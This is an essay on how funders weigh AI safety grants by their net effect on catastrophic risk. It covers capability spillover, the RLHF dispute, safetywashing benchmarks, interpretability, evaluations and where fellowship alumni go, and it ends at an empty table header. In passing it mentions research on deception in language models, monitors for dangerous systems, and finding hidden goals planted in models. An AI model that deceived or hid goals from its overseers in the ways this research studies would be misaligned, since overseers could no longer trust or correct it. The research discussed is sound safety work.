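# Judging AI safety grants by their net effect on catastrophic risk

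## What a funder is judging, and how safety work can raise risk

AI safety grantmakers give philanthropic money to people and organisations that try to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. Their grants pay for technical research into making AI systems reliable and controllable, fellowships that bring people into the field, policy institutes, public campaigns, and the founding of new organisations. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it.

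Most of these funders are concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They want to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A grant can raise or lower that risk. For example, a study of how to make a language model follow instructions may make future systems safer, but it may also give a company a better product and a reason to build the next one sooner. Funders should therefore judge a grant by its net effect, which is how much it lowers catastrophic risk minus how much it raises it, compared with not making the grant.

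### One applicant, three questions

In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety research. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it twelve days after the first conversation, according to the funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 in September 2027, according to its job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

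Anyone deciding on such a grant faces three questions, which people who argue about AI safety funding often treat as one:

1. Is this safety work?
2. Does it lower catastrophic risk on balance?
3. Is it better than the next use of the money?

A funder can usually tell from a proposal whether a project is safety work, since that depends on its subject and aims. Tsimerman's institute plainly qualifies. But the label matters little in deciding what to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in its 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that the funder would support work likely to reduce catastrophic risk whether or not the people doing it had transformative AI in mind. On that view, a project can deserve funding even if it isn't "AI safety" work.

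To judge whether the institute lowers risk on balance, the funder needs a view of how catastrophes come about. The institute's mathematicians might prove when a training method produces a system that people can trust. They might also accidentally find a training method that makes every system more capable, or spend a year in the Bay Area and then take a job at a nearby AI company. The funder needs to count all of these effects.

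To compare a grant with the next use of the money, a funder needs to know what other proposals it could fund. Funders make this comparison with a funding bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar that they accept. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to leave room for its most important bets. It also names staff time as its main constraint, so investigating one applicant leaves less time for others.

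Invented figures show how the answers can differ. Call a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe a risk unit. Suppose that $10 million for a mathematics institute produces theorems that lower risk by 8 units, along with a faster training method that brings powerful systems sooner and raises risk by 11. The institute does real safety work, but the grant raises risk by 3 units compared with the funder doing nothing. Now suppose that the faster method turns out to be minor and raises risk by only 2 units. The grant then lowers risk by 6 units overall, but it is still the wrong choice if the same money and staff time could have gone to computer-security work that lowers risk by 10.

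Showing that a project speeds up AI a little is not enough to show that it does net harm. The researchers' sincerity can justify calling the project safety work, but it doesn't show that the project reduces risk on balance.

### Sign uncertainty

In a 2020 essay, Muehlhauser gave the name "sign uncertainty" to not knowing whether an action does more good than harm, as distinct from not knowing how much good it does. He gave two examples in which a funder could achieve its aim and still do more harm than good. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum by raising economic growth, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards.

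In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen quoted both examples again in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* to explain why Open Philanthropy had begun with academic research, new institutions and training. They added that experts still disagree about how policy choices would change the risks.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser calculated how uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm affects its value. His example is a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. Each unit then costs $50,000, twice as much as before, even though the grant is still twice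 as likely to do great good as great harm.

If a grant of cost *C* has a chance *p* of doing good *B* and a chance *q* of doing harm *H*, each unit of expected net benefit costs *C* / (*pB* − *qH*). As *q* increases, that cost rises slowly at first and then very fast. The rows for 0% and 20% below are Muehlhauser's, and the others apply the same formula with the chance of success held at 40%.

| Chance of harm | Chance of no effect | Expected benefit (units) | Cost per unit |
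|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 30 | about $33,300 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 | no benefit at any price |

Both grants lower risk in expectation, but a funder who pays at most $40,000 per unit would accept the one with a 10% chance of harm and reject the one with a 20% chance. Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether goals would help or harm pushed some of them below Open Philanthropy's threshold, often enough to shape what it funded. He described this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special rule for harm.

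By the same figures, a harmful failure costs more than an empty one. Both waste the $1 million, but the harmful one also wipes out 100 units gained from other grants. At $25,000 a unit, the funder must spend another $2.5 million on harmless grants to replace them. A funder that practices hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants fail because a few very large successes can make up for the rest, can therefore absorb many empty failures but far fewer harmful ones. Harm also tends to outlast the grant. A funder can stop paying a research team that finds nothing, but nobody can withdraw a published method that AI companies have already adopted.

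The example sets *q* at 20%, but *q* is hard to know. A real funder may have no good grounds for choosing 20% over 45%, and at 45% the expected value drops to −5 units.

### Routes to harm

A safety grant can raise catastrophic risk in at least six ways.

- Part of a project's results can make AI systems more powerful or bring powerful systems sooner, which is capability spillover.
- A grant can strengthen an AI company by giving it money, useful research or a reputation for responsibility, and the company can use any of these to build faster.
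- People who learned their trade on a safety grant can move to AI companies and end up improving the products.
- A safety test that a dangerous system passes can falsely reassure a company or a government, which then releases the system with less care than it would have taken without the test.
- Advocacy can provoke a political backlash that makes later safety laws harder to pass.
- A mediocre project can crowd out a better one by taking up the researchers, the attention or the other donors that the better one needed.

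Crowding out is easy to count twice. If the funder's own $10 million could have done more elsewhere, that is part of comparing the grant with the next use of the money. Crowding out is on this list because of the harm to third parties. For example, an institute that hires thirty mathematicians may take some of them from a stronger safety team, and the loss to that team is part of the institute's net effect.

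Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes. It had serious doubts about whether the programme had done good or harm, because the programme had had opportunities to help speed up AI. The closure is evidence that Lightcone's leaders took capability spillover (also called "capabilities externalities") seriously, though it does not establish that the programme did harm. In 2020, Muehlhauser's experience had suggested to him that technical grants were much safer in this respect than policy grants, and the closure gives some reason to doubt that.

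Some of these mechanisms count as harm only on certain views about AI. Berger and Oehlsen credited safety work with making new technology more useful and giving it "social license", meaning public consent to its use. A funder who thinks that faster adoption leaves too little time for safeguards must count the same effect as a harm. People also disagree about whether helping AI companies is good. Campos and Schiff report that one camp sees OpenAI and Anthropic as far more worried about risk than rivals such as Meta, and so welcomes their success. The other camp holds them chiefly responsible for speeding AI up and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. Staff can also move in either direction between AI companies and safety projects. Coefficient Giving now wants employees of leading AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects.

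In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient Giving funds, reports hearing from some grantmakers who regretted grants they had come to see as harmful. They mentioned advocacy that set off a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. The guide names no grants and gives no count, so it supports the claim that such harm happens but doesn't show how often.

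Backlash is especially hard to attribute to a particular grant. Leading the Future, an American super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It may not have been a reaction to safety advocacy, since Berger and Oehlsen traced the well-financed opposition to AI's growing economic importance, which would have been there without any grants. By October 2026 the super PAC was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. A funder who had ruled out advocacy in 2025 for fear of the opposition would have overestimated how long that opposition could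 keep up its fundraising.

### The size and make-up of the funding

These judgments once concerned small sums. The 80,000 Hours guide estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. It gives no breakdown, but the figure cannot include all of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI that year. The guide's best guess for all philanthropic giving to AI safety up to mid-2026 is less than $5 billion, with Coefficient Giving supplying well over half of the money through 2024.

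Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, which the same team handles. The 80,000 Hours guide gives a 2025 total of over $400 million, a figure Coefficient Giving shared privately with the guide's author. A broader definition that includes AI policy may explain the difference.

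Individual grants have grown with the totals. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Meanwhile, approval procedures have become lighter. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so there may be only two people who could notice that a grant would raise risk before it is paid.

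The other large new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds 26% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130 billion in March 2026, when Observer reported the foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion that year. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024. The $1 billion covers far more than safety. The foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three initial programmes, alongside one on curing diseases, and even AI resilience includes protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics.

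Much larger sums may come from people who grew rich at AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL, November 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. These figures cover every cause the donors may favour, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the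 share that will go to AI safety.

The philanthropic totals also leave out money from governments, companies and political committees. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a research fund that had more than £27 million by February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Funding also varies widely between countries. Independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money", in the words of ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, partly because Chinese charity law makes independent organisations hard to fund.

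Much of the field's money depends on the value of the industry it is meant to make safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that long-standing funders such as Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI valuations, as are AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest, as Tuna explained in Forbes India's *Change agents*. They no longer profit personally from the stake, but the amount available for future grants still depends on what Anthropic is worth.

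## Technical research: weighing safety gains against faster AI progress

A funder can get a first idea of a technical proposal's net effect, including any capability spillover, from four questions.

1. What result does the researcher expect? A project on deception in language models might end in a paper that documents the problem, a tool that detects it or a training method that prevents it. A company can build the training method into its next product, but it can do much less with the paper.
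2. Who would use the result? A government testing body, a company's safety team and its product team would each put the same tool to different uses.
3. Would AI companies produce it anyway for commercial reasons, and how much later?
4. Does it improve safety relative to capability, or does it improve both together?

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, and two of its topics differ in how much they are likely to speed up AI progress. One is "robust unlearning", which means deleting dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from a trained model. This is unlikely to make a model more powerful, and companies have only a modest commercial reason to work on it because customers seldom pay more for a model that knows less. The other is training models that are weak when they answer at once and much stronger when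 they first write out their reasoning. This helps safety because people can read the reasoning and look for signs of trouble. But companies also want models that reason at length, because those models solve harder problems. Before funding such a project, a funder should ask how much of the work goes into making the reasoning readable and how much into making it effective.

The fourth question comes from a principle called differential technology development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) observe that some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them at lower risk, as low-emission energy can replace fossil fuels. They propose that governments, philanthropic research funders and others use these relationships by changing when each technology arrives. In their summary of the preprint, they credit the idea to the philosopher Nick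 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

A grant can speed up a dangerous technology and still lower risk. Suppose companies would build a dangerous kind of system in January 2030 and a reliable monitor for it in April 2030, leaving three months without protection. If a grant brings the monitor forward by six months, to October 2029, and the system by one month, to December 2029, the monitor arrives first. If the grant instead brings both forward by six months, the unprotected period is still three months, and everyone has six months less to prepare in other ways.

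The principle is harder to apply when a safeguard depends on the risky technology. Researchers can't test a monitor on a kind of system that nobody has built, so some work that seems only to speed up AI progress may be needed to build the safeguard. The best-known defence of a disputed safety technique relies on this point.

### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a large number of a language model's answers. Researchers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the language model to imitate good answers that people have written or picked out.

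Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research. Geoffrey Irving started the larger team that applied it to language models, and Christiano took over when Irving left. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good.

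He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, since people cannot reliably rate actions whose consequences they don't understand. He wanted to get to more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. Those methods also train a model on expensive human judgments, which most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. Building simple RLHF would show that such training could work, teach safety researchers to turn theory into working systems, and give them real failures to study.

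As for the harm, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it themselves once it did matter. He also doubted that leaving AI hard to use would delay progress much, because he thought people would underestimate the systems for longer, then spend faster once they noticed what the systems could do, making later progress more abrupt.

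In a footnote he made what he called a wild guess at the damage. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had probably made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

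Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, made the most detailed reply, in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since the only other company with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

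Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free, easy-to-use chat assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. Neither man had much clear evidence. Christiano said that comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the next with RLHF, showed real but modest differences, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, known as Sydney, whose erratic behaviour he thought made it economically unviable. But he was relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and other commenters thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

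They came closer to agreeing on the amount of money after Habryka explained that he was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of that total, was plausible, and they went on to argue about how much the money would speed up AI progress.

| Cause of the acceleration | Estimate by | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
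| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 week if the rise lasts a single year |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as an average dollar of AI investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone is at least four to eight weeks.

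A gap this large can determine whether the research raises or lowers risk overall. As an invented example, if RLHF research lowered catastrophic risk by 20 units before counting acceleration, and each day of acceleration added one unit, the net effect would be a 16-unit reduction with four days of acceleration but an 8-unit increase with four weeks.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety team's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did net harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has effects even if somebody else would have done it later, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the total negative. He was right on both points, but his answer also limits his own defence. If a company would have developed RLHF two years later, the safety team is responsible for two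 years of earlier products and gets credit for two years of earlier safety research. A funder who discounts the harm because companies would have developed RLHF anyway has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

Christiano acknowledged a problem with the benefit, too. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected them to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on something else. If the main reason to develop RLHF early was to start sooner on the methods that build on it, and those methods had to wait for bigger models, the head start was worth much less than he had hoped. This seems to weaken his case more than the argument about investment does, because it holds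 even if the acceleration was only a few days.

### Measuring spillover

Christiano and Habryka were guessing at the effects of finished work. A funder would rather have a measurement, and in 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed one. Researchers would test a method on general capabilities as well as its safety goal, and report whether it improved safety without making the model more capable.

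Suppose a team applies a new training method to a model. Afterwards the model resists 80% of attempts to make it misbehave, up from 60%, while its score on a general knowledge test stays at 70%. The team has improved safety relative to capability. If the knowledge score had also risen to 78%, the method might have made the model more capable overall, and the funder would need to ask how much of the safety gain came from that general improvement.

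*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safety properties, mostly measure how capable a model is. If a benchmark does, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and present the result as safety progress. The paper calls this "safetywashing".

They collected scores for 27 base models, which have had only their initial training, and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of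 *B* multiplied by those weights:

capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Finally, the researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, −100% means they are in reverse order, and 0% means they have no relationship.

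| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions for the same supervision research | GPQA | 77.7% |
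| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

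The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with an 80% correlation to capability was as closely tied to it as an ordinary capability test. The paper found that around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. MT-Bench was one of them, which matters to the RLHF dispute because RLHF trains models towards the answers that people prefer. People prefer smarter assistants, according to the paper, so training a model to please them can be hard to tell apart from making it smarter.

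The study compares finished models with one another, whereas a funder wants to know what one method does to one model. It therefore doesn't show that a project aimed at a highly correlated benchmark will speed up AI. A high correlation mainly suggests that the property will improve as companies build bigger models, which is a reason to fund something else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The strongly negative result for weapons knowledge is also nearly true by definition, since a model that does well on science tests will tend to know more dangerous science.

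The sample is also only 26 models, so a correlation below about 39% is not clearly distinguishable from zero, and the figures for fairness and calibration could reflect no relationship. Models from the same company share data and methods, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships can change. The paper suggests that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct, but those tests now mostly track general performance.

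Ren and colleagues' most useful point for grantmaking is that grant applications are one source of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when safety funders are paying. They don't estimate how often this happens. They also doubt that researchers will keep to good habits, such as comparing methods on a single fixed model, once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder can require grantees to report safety and capability scores for the same model before and after applying their method.

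At least one company has asked for similar research. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One of the suggested topics is whether training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as finding and patching software flaws, more than its offensive ones. The proposed experiment is to train a model for defence and then measure how much each set of skills improves. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a gap may exist only because the training suppressed the offensive skills, and that an attacker may be able to restore them. This warning applies to all such scores.

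### Interpretability and evaluations

Few technical grants have been measured even this much. For most topics, a funder has to reason from what the research has produced so far. Two popular topics, interpretability and evaluations, carry different risks.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI in 2017 and now heads Anthropic, has argued for it in terms close to differential technology development. He believes that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can change the order in which things are built, and he wants interpretability to come early.

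*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues that researchers will understand models well enough to make them dangerously capable before they understand them well enough to make them safe. The anonymous grantmaker who wrote it, who gives away a private donor's money mostly in grants below $50,000, therefore considers interpretability "mostly harmful to fund", with rare exceptions. People who worry that interpretability research will help make models more capable often mention Hyena, a 2023 language model design, because the paper that introduced it cites Anthropic's work on induction heads (parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text).

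A citation is weak evidence of spillover, though. The designers might have reached the same result without the interpretability work, and many promising designs never make it into a leading model. A critic of the worry, commenting on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, says that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The critic adds that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good.

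The safety benefits have been modest too. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that interpretability had found few real-world applications and had seldom outperformed methods that treat the model as a black box. It still wanted to fund more of this research, and marked practical applications as one of its favourite topics. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends testing methods on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model.

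If interpretability has rarely beaten simpler methods, it probably hasn't sped up AI much either. The larger downside so far may be that it took researchers' time away from other safety work, which is a loss even if no AI company ever uses their results. Interpretability could speed up AI more as it becomes more practical. One task DeepMind's team lists is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which would be as useful to a product team as to a safety team. A funder who worries about a particular result can ask for limits on its publication.

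Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do, carry a more direct risk. A good test warns governments and the public when systems reach some level of ability. But it also supplies hard tasks with answers that a computer can check, which reinforcement learning needs. The anonymous grantmaker objects to evaluations partly for this reason, and partly because a warning cannot fix a misaligned system. GPQA's designers originally meant it for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but AI companies now mostly report it as a measure of scientific ability.

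The best-known dispute of this kind concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, built the set and announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't disclose this publicly until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch held back the rest from OpenAI.

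Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from a private test without training on it. It can try several training methods, see which one scores best and use that one for its next model. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule this out. There is also a market for tasks made specifically for training, and Mechanize, a company founded by former Epoch staff, supplies it.

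The FrontierMath problems had warning value because they let outsiders follow progress in mathematics after models had mastered easier tests. How much a test helps companies depends on its subject and on who holds the answers. Companies want models that are better at mathematics, but they have much less use for models that score higher on tests of biological weapons knowledge. A funder can support a mathematics test on the condition that an independent group keeps the problems and runs the tests.

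### Spillover beside company spending

The effect of these grants on AI progress may seem too small to matter now that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 was between 0.07% and 0.18% of Habryka's rough figures for total AI investment in 2023. If each of those dollars sped up AI as much as an average dollar of AI investment, and progress is proportional to spending, the year's grants would have brought powerful AI closer by between 6 and 15 hours. The first assumption is surely too pessimistic for safety work, and investment has grown since 2023, so the true figure should be lower.

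Christiano made the same argument without the arithmetic. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and they aren't trying to speed it up, so he expected them to account for only a small part of total AI progress. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion.

The exceptions matter because an idea can have effects far out of proportion to its cost. Every company can copy a published training method. A method that makes training 1% more efficient is worth about $1 million a year to an industry that spends $100 million a year on training, and about $1 billion a year to one that spends $100 billion. So as companies spend more, the average grant becomes less important, while a rare breakthrough becomes more valuable to them.

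How much a breakthrough accelerates AI also depends on how long the companies would have taken to find it themselves. The acceleration is roughly the increase in the speed of progress multiplied by that delay. If a method speeds up progress by 1% and companies would have found it two years later, it brings powerful AI closer by about seven days. If they would have found it two months later, it brings powerful AI closer by about 14 hours.

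AI systems now do part of the research at AI companies, which should shorten the time the companies would take to reach a result without a grant, especially on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. This includes safety results, so a grant for something the companies would soon have produced is worth less than it used to be. Philanthropic money helps most where companies have little commercial reason to look, because the safety result might otherwise come years later or not at all.

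Speeding up AI by a week also does more harm than it used to. In his footnote, Christiano wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018. That reason no longer holds. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave less than $200,000 a week to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about $19 million a week in 2026. Losing a week now means losing roughly a hundred times as much paid safety work, although money is only a crude measure of what that work achieves.

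Most technical proposals will bring powerful AI closer by only minutes or hours, so a funder short of staff time needn't estimate this for each one. General training methods and large sets of automatically scored tasks do deserve an estimate, because a company could use either within weeks.

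## Training people and founding organisations

A funder can at least describe in advance the result that a research grant pays for, but a grant for a fellowship or a new organisation pays for people, who then choose their own jobs. GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance that runs fellowships, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025.

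Funders call this work field-building or capacity-building, and spend heavily on it. Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. The same guide puts the number of people working full time on AI risk in 2025 at over a thousand.

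The usual argument for these grants is that they multiply the amount of safety work people do. Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into safety work for life has nearly doubled their own contribution. But the grants can multiply harm in the same way if the friend ends up spending that career making AI systems more powerful.

### Estimating effects through careers

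To estimate the net effect of a training grant, a funder can list the places where participants are likely to work and guess what share will go to each. The funder then estimates how much a typical participant would lower or raise risk at each place. Finally, the funder estimates where the same people would have worked without the programme, and counts only the difference in risk.

The figures below are invented. They show effects for 100 participants in a fellowship, in risk units, where a plus sign means lower risk.

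| Where participants work | Effect per person | With the fellowship | Without it | Difference | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety group | +0.2 | 35 | 25 | +10 | +2 |
| Government | +0.2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +1 |
| AI company, safety team | +0.1 | 35 | 10 | +25 | +2.5 |
| AI company, other work | −0.5 | 6 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| Outside AI | 0 | 14 | 56 | −42 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 100 | | +4.5 |

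A funder who looked only at where alumni ended up would credit the fellowship with 9.5 units, more than twice the true figure, because many alumni would have gone into safety work anyway.

Whether the fellowship raises or lowers risk overall depends on the third row. If each person on a company's safety team raises risk by 0.2 units instead of lowering it by 0.1, the fellowship raises risk by 3 units. It breaks even if each person raises risk by 0.08 units, so even mildly harmful jobs can make the whole grant harmful.

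The table assumes that the fellowship either caused a participant to enter safety work or made no difference. But many participants would have entered later without it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker whom Bergal quotes, thinks a career grant and the GovAI fellowship got him into AI governance much faster, though he would probably have ended up there anyway. A funder should credit that support with the time he gained and whatever he learned, not the rest of his career.

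Estimates of the effect of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, depend heavily on what its students would have done without the courses. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people just 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. If it is 1%, BlueDot is responsible for about 10 careers.

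### Where fellows go

The best-documented programme is MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Around 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, so roughly one in 18 got an offer. Fellows that summer were due a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and a $12,000 computing budget.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), either in a job or independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS first published this figure as 7%, then corrected it because it included alumni who had finished the programme or answered the survey too late to count. Including late answers, three alumni of the first four programmes reported capabilities work, two of whom worked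 at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni did not respond. If one in ten of those had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 6%. People who have left the field seem less likely to fill in a survey from an AI safety programme, so the reported share is probably too low.

The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is less useful. MATS collected 123 responses from alumni who chose to take part, gives no response rate, and warns that engaged and successful alumni are over-represented. Adding up its cohort figures, which cover 106 respondents, puts about 95% at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced systems). Either most respondents were counted in both groups or the classification is wrong. The accompanying summary gives a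 range of 50% to over 80% for safety organisations. A funder can't reliably tell from these figures what share of alumni work at AI companies.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety and that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Clay called the 80% preliminary because he had judged by eye who counted as working in safety. His sample also leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn.

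| Data | People | Now in AI safety | Capabilities or other AI company work | Response rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
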